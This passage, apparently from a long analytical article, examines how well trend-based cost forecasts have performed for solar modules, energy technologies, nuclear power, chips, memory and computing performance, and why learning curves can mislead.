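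Manufacturers may have absorbed some of that extra fall by accepting lower margins. When the benchmark for TOPCon modules hit a then-record low of $0.140 in November 2023, Chinese factories were running at only about 60% of capacity, according to pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023). Sellers with idle factories may accept prices too low to sustain for long. Policy later pushed the price up. The benchmark rose to $0.115 on 20 January as buyers and sellers adjusted to the removal of China's export tax rebates, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). Most of the forecast's apparent improvement between the table's two columns dates from those few weeks.

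The size of the forecast error also depends on where the buyer is. Farmer and Lafond used a worldwide average selling price, whereas the benchmark covers exports from China. In the United States, S&P Global (2026) put the average delivered price of TOPCon modules at 34.4 cents in the first quarter of 2026, roughly three times the Chinese and European prices. That is about 25 cents in 2013 dollars, close to the median forecast for 2026. If a tenth of the world's modules sold at the US price and the rest at the Chinese one, the average in August 2026 would have been about 13 cents, and the forecast would still have been too high, by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.9.

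### Trend forecasts and energy models side by side

The errors of the solar forecasts look surprisingly similar in one table. The energy-model rows refer to whole systems, and the other rows refer to modules.

| Forecast | Start | Horizon | Forecast fall per year | Actual fall per year | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy models, average | 2010 | 10 years | 2.6% | 15% | 3.9 |
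| Energy models, fastest | 2010 | 10 years | under 6% | 15% | over 2.7 |
| Farmer and Lafond | 2013 | 12 years | 10% | 19% | 3.8 |
| Rate from Lafond and colleagues | 2013 | 12 years | 11% | 19% | 2.9 |

The last column is a little unfair to the trend forecasts, which covered two more years and a faster fall in costs. It is better to compare both methods over the same decade. If someone in 2010 had projected that system costs would fall at a log rate of 0.10 a year, they would have forecast that the $100 system would cost $37 in 2020. It actually cost $20, so the forecast would have been 1.9 times too high, compared with 3.9 times for the average energy model. This comparison still slightly favors the trend method, because Farmer and Lafond estimated the 0.10 rate from data up to 2013, and for modules rather than whole systems.

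Extending the trend roughly halved the error and gave a range that contained the outcome, but the remaining error was still large. The people who made these comparisons are not disinterested, because J. Doyne Farmer is an author of the two module forecasts and of the audit of energy models. But the gap between projected falls of under 6% a year and the actual 15% doesn't depend on the choice of statistical method.

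### Asking experts instead

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask experts for a range of future costs and how likely they think each part of the range is. Experts can consider things that past cost data leave out, such as a new factory design or a planned subsidy, so they might forecast better than a formula. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*.

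Meng and colleagues had expert forecasts and cost records for six technologies. For each technology, they also generated forecasts from several past dates using two trend methods, Wright's law and Moore's law, and compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019. The trend methods' ranges were better than the experts' at capturing the 2019 costs, and their medians were closer to those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. They attribute this to a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces.

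CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a news release from an Italian climate research centre, includes the researchers' own caution that the study covers one particular period and a set of correlated technologies. Governments that subsidised solar often subsidised wind too, so six technologies beating their forecasts is weaker evidence than six separate surprises. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, long-range errors tended slightly towards optimism, so the study's results don't show that trend forecasts are generally too pessimistic.

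Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030 for ten technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas did, which is worrying because the experts had the worse record. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in earlier reviews, where many expert forecasts were not very accurate and outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges too often.

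In a 2015 survey, wind specialists expected the cost of wind energy to fall 35–41% by 2050. Over the next five years, costs fell much faster than they had predicted. Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), and experts now expected costs to fall 37–49% from that lower level by 2050. Their forecast of the cost in 2050 was about half the earlier one.

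The experts had revised their estimate of current costs much more than their forecast of how fast costs would fall. Their new forecast works out to a decline of 1.5–2.2% a year over 30 years, compared with about 1.2–1.5% in the first survey. The wind-turbine series used by Lafond and colleagues fell 3.7% a year. The experts may be right that progress will slow, but their forecast is for 2050, so it is much too early to tell. If the trend continues, forecasters who correct the starting point after each surprise and keep nearly the same rate of decline will keep overestimating costs.

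One explanation is that experts fear ridicule. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* quotes the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir as saying that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years. That is 15% a year, the rate at which the cost of solar systems fell between 2010 and 2020.

Experts have sometimes forecast about as well as formulas. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with a 2008 study by Curtright and colleagues, which asked experts how likely modules were to cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives about a 75% chance, and the experts' answers were broadly similar. By 2023, Chinese modules were selling for less than half the $0.30 threshold.

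A newer approach uses experts to assess the technology and data to estimate its cost. *Experience Rates of Current and Future Geothermal Power Technologies* (2026) describes this method, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised for each site. The researchers then look up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test took place after the costs were known and a wide enough range will overlap almost any cost.

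### When solar and battery prices rose

In the mid-2000s, demand for solar panels outgrew the supply of polysilicon, the purified silicon that most panels contain, and panel prices stopped falling for several years. A forecaster who looked at only those years would have expected prices to stay roughly flat. A flat forecast of system costs made in 2010 would have been five times too high by 2020. A forecaster who used a longer record would have done better, because the plateau was a small part of it.

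Solar's 2025 price fell within the forecast range partly because the price rise during the plateau had widened that range. Farmer and Lafond say that their estimate of solar's volatility, and therefore their range, is fairly large because prices departed so far from the trend in those years. If prices had fallen smoothly through the 2000s, with a volatility of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the 95% range for 2025 would have started at about 8 cents, and the actual price, 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars, would have fallen below it.

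Polysilicon became expensive again in early 2021 and solar prices edged up. Gambhir suggested to Quartz that prices might hit floors as they fell. Any such floor was below 2021 prices, since modules were at record lows by November 2023 and the TOPCon benchmark was 37% lower still two years later.

Battery prices had a similar interruption in 2022, when the average price of a lithium-ion pack rose 7% to $151 per kilowatt-hour, the first increase in BloombergNEF's annual survey. Way and colleagues put the long-run fall in battery costs at close to 10% a year. Applying that rate to the 2022 price gives a forecast of $122 for 2024, 6% above the actual price of $115. Assuming that prices would keep rising 7% a year would have given a forecast of $173.

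In both episodes, forecasters who ignored the recent rise did better. This is weak evidence for ignoring such rises in general, since people cite the solar and battery episodes because the fall resumed.

### Nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants varied widely but generally increased by a factor of two or three after the industry began in the 1950s. For several decades, forecasts were consistently too low by about a factor of three. Energy models overestimated solar costs by about as much. Experts seem to have underestimated how much costs could change in either direction, so pessimism about new technology alone does not explain both errors.

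French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build over time, even though a single state-owned utility built dozens of similar ones in quick succession, which should have favoured learning by doing. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study estimated that the construction cost per unit of capacity had roughly tripled in real terms, which he called negative learning. The utility had not published the cost of each reactor, so he inferred costs from its yearly investment spending. In 2012 the French national audit office released construction costs, and Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used them to show that later reactors did cost more than the first ones, but that the increase was much smaller than Grubler had estimated.

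The dispute affects the size of the error but not its direction. On either set of figures, a forecaster who assumed the 20% learning rate familiar from aircraft would have predicted a substantial fall in costs, but costs rose. Fitting the curve to nuclear power's own costs would have avoided this error, but only once enough plants had been completed, and each plant takes many years to build. Hinkley Point C in Britain, which Farmer and Lafond listed as due to start in 2023, was still under construction in 2026.

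Way and colleagues believe that the great majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and that only a select group, including solar, wind and batteries, have steadily become cheaper. For example, companies have captured carbon dioxide commercially for about 50 years, mainly to push more oil out of wells, and the cost has not fallen.

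## How accurate was Moore's law for chips?

Moore's law has been a good forecast of the number of components on a chip, which is what Moore wrote about. People also use the name for three other trends, for which it has been less accurate. Clock speeds stopped climbing around 2004, although the industry's forecasters had expected them to rise several-fold. The cost of a transistor fell more slowly than the usual rule implied, and some chip buyers complained that it stopped falling after 2012. Computing performance per dollar is still improving, but economists disagree about how fast it improved after 2004.

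### Components per chip

In 1965 Moore forecast that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, used a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits as his latest data point. He reported that his forecast had come true, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. The chip reaches 65,000 components only if each bit counts as about four. If each bit counts as one, the chip had only a quarter of the forecast number. Even that fourfold shortfall comes from a small error in the rate, since the count would have doubled eight times in ten years instead of ten, or once every 15 months instead of every 12.

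Memory was also the most favourable case. Intel's 8080 microprocessor, from 1974, had only about 5,000 transistors.

Moore then forecast slower growth. WikiChip quotes him as expecting the count to double about every two years "by the end of the decade", although his curve still showed a doubling every year. He based the forecast on what had driven past growth: finer lines, larger chips and cleverer design. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, enough to fit 25 times as many components into the same area. Moore thought designers had little wasted space left to remove, so later growth would have to come from finer lines and larger chips alone.

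The one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s are a convenient test of the revision. They had about 2.1 million components, with one transistor and one capacitor per bit. Doubling every two years from 65,000 in 1975 gives the same figure for 1985. But Moore's wording also allows the slowdown to start later. If the count had doubled every year until 1980 and every two years after that, it would have reached 12 million by 1985, nearly six times the actual number. Doubling every year throughout would have given 67 million.

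The two-year rule has held up well since then. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling every 2.0 years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) also finds a doubling time of about 24 months over 40 years. A popular version of the law uses 18 months. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) traces that figure to memory chips whose capacity quadrupled every three years. Over 50 years, the 18-month version predicts about 300 times as many transistors as the two-year version.

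Shrinking components explain only part of this growth. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimate in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the area of a component shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014. That is a halving every 2.4 years, so much of the rest of the growth must have come from larger chips.

Components have also shrunk less steadily than the number per chip has grown. Chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing generation, or node, about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years from then until 2014. Intel then took more than five years to introduce its next node. Component counts kept rising because other manufacturers, notably TSMC in Taiwan, moved ahead of Intel.

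### Clock speed

For decades, smaller transistors also made processors faster without making them much hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and lower the voltage by 30% too. Capacitance falls 30% and the transistor can switch about 40% more often, so its power is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48 of what it was. Twice as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre and each uses half the power, so the chip runs faster and gives off no more heat per unit of area.

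This only works while the voltage keeps falling. By the early 2000s, engineers could not lower it much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With a fixed voltage, power per transistor stays almost unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98), and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every node. Clock speeds stalled around 2003–2004 because removing that much heat would have required expensive cooling.

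The industry's forecasters did not foresee that clock speeds would stall. Chipmakers and their suppliers published a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its 2001 edition predicted that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016. The fastest processor Intel shipped in those years ran at about 4 gigahertz, so the forecasts were too high by factors of at least 1.7, 2.9 and 7. IBM's fastest mainframe processor, with advanced cooling, reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012, less than half the roadmap's figure for 2010. The 2003 edition raised the 2010 forecast to about 15 gigahertz, just as clock speeds were stalling.

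These forecasts were careful. Leading experts in the technology wrote the 2001 edition, and they assumed growth of about 21% a year, well below the rate of the 1990s. They expected engineers to solve the heat problem, as engineers had solved earlier ones.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Multiple cores help only with work that software can divide into parts and run at the same time. Flamm found that Intel desktop processors' performance on standard test programs that don't depend on heavy arithmetic rose about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33–34% a year from then until 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Component counts kept growing on schedule throughout, so they became a poor guide to how fast a single program would run.

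### Cost per transistor

Flamm breaks the manufacturing cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per transistor

In theory, each new node halves the area per transistor. If the processing cost stays constant, the cost of a transistor also halves. It then falls 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years and 29% a year when they arrive every two.

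The processing cost stayed roughly constant for decades because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on. They last did so around 2002, when they moved to 300-millimetre wafers. In 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node, but they weren't available when that node arrived in 2012, and Flamm considers it highly uncertain that they ever will be. Without larger wafers, Intel's processing cost per unit of area rose about 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. At most nodes, area per transistor also fell by only about 38% instead of 50%, mainly because the wiring had become more complex.

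In 2002, a forecaster using the two-year rule would have expected a transistor in 2014 to cost 1.6% as much as in 2002. It actually cost 11% as much, seven times the forecast, according to figures Intel gave its investors in 2015. The cost fell about 17% a year instead of the forecast 29%.

Even this is uncertain, because Intel had given investors different figures in 2012. For the same nodes, from early 2004 to mid-2012, the 2012 figures show costs falling about 23% a year and the later ones show about 15%. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of area per transistor. The 2012 figures also show cost declines slowing after 2007, while the later ones show them speeding up at the most recent nodes.

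Delays also slow the yearly fall in cost per transistor. In 2015 Intel projected that transistors at its next node would cost 41% less, and it expected the node to take three years, which works out to a fall of 16% a year. The node took more than five years, so even if Intel was right about the cost, the fall was just under 10% a year.

Companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that their cost per transistor stopped falling or rose at the 20- and 22-nanometre nodes. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next. One reason is the cost of photomasks, the patterned plates used to print circuits. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at the 130-nanometre node in 2001, and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if the customer orders 5,000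 wafers, but $28,000 if it orders 500. Flamm estimates that processing a wafer at that node costs only about $6,000 to $10,000. So Intel's cost per transistor could keep falling while a smaller company's did not, and a single forecast for both would have been wrong for one of them.

### Memory prices

Memory chips are standard products that many buyers trade, so their price history is unusually good, and it is a severe test of trend forecasts. Flamm's price indexes for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, cover 1974 to 2016. The table uses them for a simple hindcast, where each forecast assumes that the rate of price change over the previous several years will continue. Most forecasts run for about five years, and the 2005 one for nearly seven. The last two rows use Korean export prices.

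| Forecast made in | Previous fall per year | Later fall per year | Actual price divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 46% | 43% | 1.2 |
| 1985 | 43% | 25% | 4.2 |
| 1990 | 25% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 1995 | 17% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 2005 | 29% | 38% | 0.40 |
| 2011 | 38% | rise of 2% | 12 |

In Nagy and colleagues' tests of 62 technologies, a typical five-year forecast was off by a factor of about 1.24. Of the chip forecasts here, only the 1980 one was that accurate. A longer record would not have helped much in 2011, since joining the two series and using the average fall since 1974 still gives a forecast about ten times too low.

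Flamm attributes the slow declines of 1985–1995 partly to trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Asian producers. After 2011, physical limits on shrinking memory cells slowed the fall in costs. By then three companies made 80–90% of the world's DRAM, which may also have kept prices up.

Wright's law does not solve the problem. In a 1994 study of seven generations of DRAM, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow used quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%, the same as the traditional rate for aircraft. At that rate, cumulative production would have to double 2.8 times a year for prices to fall 46% a year. This can happen in the first years of a new chip but not for long, so much of the long-run fall must have come from replacing one generation with the next. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation did little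 to lower the cost of the next. A forecaster who fits one curve to all the memory ever made is therefore combining two different processes, learning within a generation and moving to a new one.

A memory shortage in 2025 and 2026 raised prices sharply. Memory makers had moved production towards the specialised memory in AI chips, leaving less for ordinary computers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised the contract price of one common 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September to $239. A forecast that prices would keep falling 30% a year would have been 41% too low after two months. In February 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to nearly double in the first quarter. Shortages in this industry have usually ended when new factories opened, but we cannot predict when that will happen from a trend line.

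### Computing performance per dollar

In a 2007 study, William Nordhaus traced computing costs back to calculation by hand. He found that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. The rapid improvement began around the Second World War, more than a decade before the first integrated circuit. Computing therefore kept getting cheaper as the technology changed from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and chips. When he measured computers by what they could do instead of what they contained, he also found that prices had fallen much faster than official statistics showed.

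Byrne and colleagues found a large error of this kind in the official US price index for microprocessors, which appears to be a matched-model index of Intel's posted prices. Their hedonic index adjusts for quality using scores on standard test programs. The table also includes an alternative hedonic index that adjusts for technical characteristics such as clock speed and core count.

| Average fall in price per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
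|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, test scores | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics | 41% | 18% | 14% |

Over the last four years, a fall of 6% a year adds up to 22%, and a fall of 42% a year adds up to 89%. Byrne and colleagues trace the gap to a change in how Intel set its posted prices. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those launched after 2009. Buyers still got more for their money because new chips were better, but an index that follows each chip's own price doesn't capture that improvement. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel really kept old chips expensive or gave discounts it did not post, so their preferred index uses only prices from a chip's first year.

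Flamm disputes their result. His own hedonic index, which adjusts for more technical characteristics, fell only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argues that characteristics also affect what a chip costs to make, so an index that adjusts only for speed can show a fall in price that is really a change in the mix of chips. In his hypothetical market, the quality-adjusted price fell by $10, but a regression that included only speed gave a fall of $75. He also found that retail prices followed Intel's posted prices in the same way before and after 2006, which is evidence against a sudden growth in hidden discounts. But his retail data end in 2010, before most of the period when the indexes are furthest apart.

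Byrne and colleagues reasonably object that the index based on characteristics implies chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013, even though their test scores kept rising. The index seems to show no progress because clock speeds had stopped rising. However, the 42% average for 2009–2013 depends heavily on one year. Byrne and colleagues' yearly estimates imply that prices fell about 64% between 2010 and 2011 and only about 22% between 2012 and 2013. Without the 2010–2011 drop, the average is about 32%.

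A rough check without regressions gives a similar answer. The average posted price of newly launched processors fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues estimate that performance after 2004 grew 29% a year on tests that use several cores, so the price per unit of performance fell about 31% a year. With Flamm's figure of 17% for a single program, the fall is about 24% a year. The official estimate of 6% was almost certainly too low, but the 42% estimate overstates the case that progress had not slowed at all.

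The latest estimate for AI chips, from the research organisation Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At 49% growth, the price of a unit of performance falls 33% a year. *Chip performance per dollar*, also from Epoch AI, explains the calculation, which divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists an estimate for ordinary processors that works out to growth of about 35% a year.

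The AI figure covers only 12 quarters, and most of the improvement came in one step. Performance per dollar grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who extended the trend in mid-2024 would have forecast about half the actual performance per dollar at the end of 2025, while extending the Blackwell period would now give a forecast of doubling every year. The range of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the 12 quarters, so it can't show how often such steps will come or how large they will be.

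The problem with the official processor index also applies to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's performance per dollar rose only about 8% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, after inflation. Nearly all the rest of the improvement in performance per dollar across AI chips came from buyers moving to other chips.

Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. The choice of performance measure may matter even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

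### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

Moore's forecast may have been accurate partly because companies planned around it. According to the Sun Journal, Moore told a reporter that he wanted to convince people that chips were the way to make electronics cheaper, and that accuracy had not been his main objective. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to double their component counts on schedule had to do the same or lose customers. Equipment suppliers needed to know years in advance what their machines would have to do. Mollick (2006) notes that people in the industry called the law "the only stable ruler", although its actual record was less impressive than the phrase suggests.

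The best evidence for this argument comes from the 1990s. SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap to speed up the introduction of new nodes, and the interval between nodes fell from three years to two. The shared plan allowed lithography, materials and design to advance together, which mattered because each was of little use without the others. Flamm judges that this coordination apparently worked for over a decade. But Intel also had its own reason to move to a two-year cycle, because by around 1990 it had fallen two to three years behind the memory makers and wanted to catch up.

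Planning cannot be the whole explanation. The count was already doubling every year before Moore published a forecast for anyone to follow. The same roadmap process set targets for clock speed, and the industry missed them by a wide margin. Intel planned for larger wafers and a three-year wait for its next node, and neither happened. A shared target probably helped companies reach what was physically and economically possible at about the same time, but it did not let them exceed those limits.

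Moore's law is weaker evidence for trend forecasting than its long record suggests, because chip companies treated it as a shared target. They spent heavily to stay on schedule, and their plans may also have discouraged them from going much faster, so errors in both directions would have been smaller than for a technology without such a target. The same method is likely to be less accurate elsewhere. The companies' commitments were also worth watching alongside the data. Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the roadmap around 2012, two years before the two-year cycle ended.

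## Why do trend forecasts of cost fail?

A cost trend reflects what producers learn from experience, other causes of falling costs, the share of cost that goes to raw materials, and sellers' profit margins. Forecasters who extend the trend assume that the combined effect of these factors will stay the same. The forecast can fail when any of them changes, and a graph of past costs usually doesn't show which of them produced the trend.

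### Lower costs also raise production

Lower costs increase sales and therefore production, but anyone who fits a learning curve to the data credits the whole relationship to learning. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, used a simple model to work out the resulting error. It has two equations:

m = h + r·g

g = ε·m + z

The symbols are:

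- m, the log rate at which cost falls each year. Price is proportional to cost, so it falls at the same rate.
- g, the log rate at which output grows. If output grows steadily, cumulative production grows at this rate too.
- r, the true learning exponent, which is the w in Wright's formula.
- h, the rate at which cost would fall without any learning, for example because of research or inventions from other industries.
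- ε, the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%.
- z, the growth in demand from causes other than price, such as rising population and income.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives m = h + r(ε·m + z). Collecting the terms in m, and then putting the result back into the second equation, gives

m = (h + r·z)/(1 − ε·r)

g = (ε·h + z)/(1 − ε·r)

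The slope of a fitted learning curve is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth of cumulative production, so the denominators cancel:

fitted slope = m/g = (h + r·z)/(ε·h + z)

The fitted slope differs from the true exponent r by h(1 − ε·r)/(ε·h + z). This error is zero if only learning lowers cost (h = 0). If h is positive, the fitted slope is too steep whenever ε·r is less than one. For a true exponent of 0.25, this happens at any elasticity ε below 4.

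Suppose there is no learning, so r = 0, and let h = 0.03, ε = 1 and z = 0.04. Cost falls at 0.03 and output grows at 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The fitted slope is 0.03/0.07 = 0.43, which gives an apparent learning rate of about 26% when the true rate is zero. That is higher than the traditional 20% for aircraft.

The slope also changes with demand. If z were 0.10 instead of 0.04, the same technology would have an apparent learning rate of 15%.

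The false learning curve would forecast cost perfectly as long as output kept growing at the same rate. But if z fell to 0.01, output growth would slow to 0.04, and the curve would predict a cost decline of only 1.7% a year when cost would really keep falling 3%. A government that relied on the curve and paid for enough production to double the cumulative total would expect cost to fall by 26%, but the extra production would have no effect on cost.

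In an earlier summary with the same title, Nordhaus (2011) tried to separate learning from time using US business productivity from 1948 to 2007. With cumulative output alone, the learning exponent was 0.278. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.149, which implies that costs fall 77% with each doubling. For that to fit the record, everything other than learning would have had to raise costs by roughly 7% a year. He also fitted learning curves to 34 industries, and the exponents with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated (0.009). Wright proposed the rule for single models of airplane, so whole industries are a harsh test of it, and the instability of these estimates doesn't show that learning is absent.

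### Wartime production

Researchers can separate the effect of learning from the effect of time only if production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow at a steady rate. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production in the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, mostly regardless of price. Orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

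The researchers regressed the monthly change in the logarithm of cost on the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The constant in the regression is the part of the fall that came with time alone. They did this for three sets of data:

| Data | Learning exponent, no time trend | Learning exponent, with time trend | Share of cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
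| Unit cost, 523 military products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier version did, that experience and time mattered about equally. So production does lower cost, contrary to the extreme case in which r is zero. But omitting the time trend made the estimated learning exponent nearly 80% too high in two of the three datasets. Nordhaus's formula gives an error of this kind even when buyers ignore price (ε = 0), because the fitted slope is then r + h/z rather than r.

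The even split is a rough average. Cumulative production and time were still fairly closely correlated, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gave each branch's contract prices a separate time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They also had no monthly data on research spending, which grew very fast during the war. Most wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs, whereas modern solar panels and chips go through many designs, so their split could be quite different.

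American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient even as weapons became cheaper. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) finds that manufacturing output per combined unit of labour and capital fell 1.4% a year from 1941. One possible reason is that a factory switching from cars to bombers loses much of the benefit of its earlier experience.

If time and experience did contribute equally to some product's falling cost, both standard forecasts would go wrong when production growth changed. Suppose cost has been falling at a log rate of 0.08 a year and production growth then halves. The contribution from experience would also halve, so cost would fall at 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 a year. After ten years, the Moore's law forecast would be 18% too low and the Wright's law forecast 22% too high.

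### What made solar modules cheaper

Even if production really does lower cost, the learning rate doesn't explain how. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke down the fall in the cost of making a solar module, from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. They started from an engineering formula:

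cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power of one module × yield)

Yield is the share of production that isn't defective. Plant costs, which include labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, fall 17% per module when the factory doubles in size.

Several of these factors changed at once, and they multiply one another, so adding up their separate effects gives the wrong total. Kavlak and colleagues solved this by multiplying the change in the logarithm of each factor by an average of the costs it affects. This average is (C₁ − C₂)/ln(C₁/C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are the starting and ending costs. Silicon fell from $10.88 per watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, so its average is $3.48. Efficiency affects all three kinds of cost, and their averages add up to $12.33. The share of sunlight that modules converted into electricity rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13/8) is 0.486,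 so better efficiency accounts for about $6 of the $25 fall.

| Cause | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

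Solar costs kept falling after 2001, but the main reason became larger factories. A forecaster in 2001 who had this breakdown would probably have considered factory size a minor factor. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that solar costs fell fairly steadily because there were many separate ways to reduce them. Increases in processor clock speed, by contrast, relied heavily on lowering the voltage, and they stalled when engineers could no longer do that.

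Learning in the everyday sense of small improvements from repeating routine work accounts for only 7% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Research accounts for 59% and economies of scale for 22%. Cumulative production may still predict cost reasonably well, because a growing market paid for the larger factories and much of the research. If half the research was private, policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the fall.

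These shares depend on how the researchers classified each improvement and modelled each cost. An earlier breakdown by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the 1980–2001 fall in cost to larger factories, compared with 8% in this one. Nemet had treated all costs, including materials, as depending on factory size.

### Cost floors

A larger factory can spread the cost of its equipment over more solar panels, but every panel still needs a sheet of glass and a frame. As other costs shrink, materials make up more of the total. In Kavlak and colleagues' data, materials other than silicon rose from 32% of the cost of a panel in 1980 to 51% in 2012. If the cost of materials can't fall, the total cost of a panel can't fall below that amount.

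Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 is materials that never get cheaper and $80 is other costs that fall 10% a year. After ten years it costs $48. A forecaster who assumes the cost will keep falling at the average rate of those ten years will predict $23 for year 20 and $11 for year 30, but the actual costs will be $30 and $23.

Cost falls at a log rate of 0.079 a year in the first five years and 0.068 in the next five. With a yearly volatility of 0.10, the difference between two five-year averages has a standard error of 0.063, so the slowdown of 0.011 would be far too small for a forecaster to distinguish from chance.

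Forecasters who expect a limit can include one in the formula. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, the two most common S-curves in technology forecasting are the logistic and the Gompertz, and both contain a term for the upper limit on performance. But that limit is hard to estimate from data collected before the curve starts to flatten.

Forecasts that assume a cost floor based on current material costs can be less accurate than forecasts with no floor. In 2012, the non-silicon materials in a solar module cost $0.56 per watt (in 2015 dollars). By November 2025, Chinese exporters were selling whole modules for about $0.07 per watt, also in 2015 dollars. Selling at a loss could explain only a small part of the eightfold gap, so the materials must have become much cheaper per watt. More efficient modules get more watts from the same sheet of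 glass, and the manufacturers of glass and frames are cutting their own costs.

Some limits on cost reduction are firmer. Yield had reached 95% by 2012 and can't exceed 100%, so eliminating every remaining defect would have cut the cost by only 5%. Factories could still grow, but making them ten times larger would have cut the total cost by about 16%, because plant costs were by then only 35% of the total.

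### Prices and profit margins

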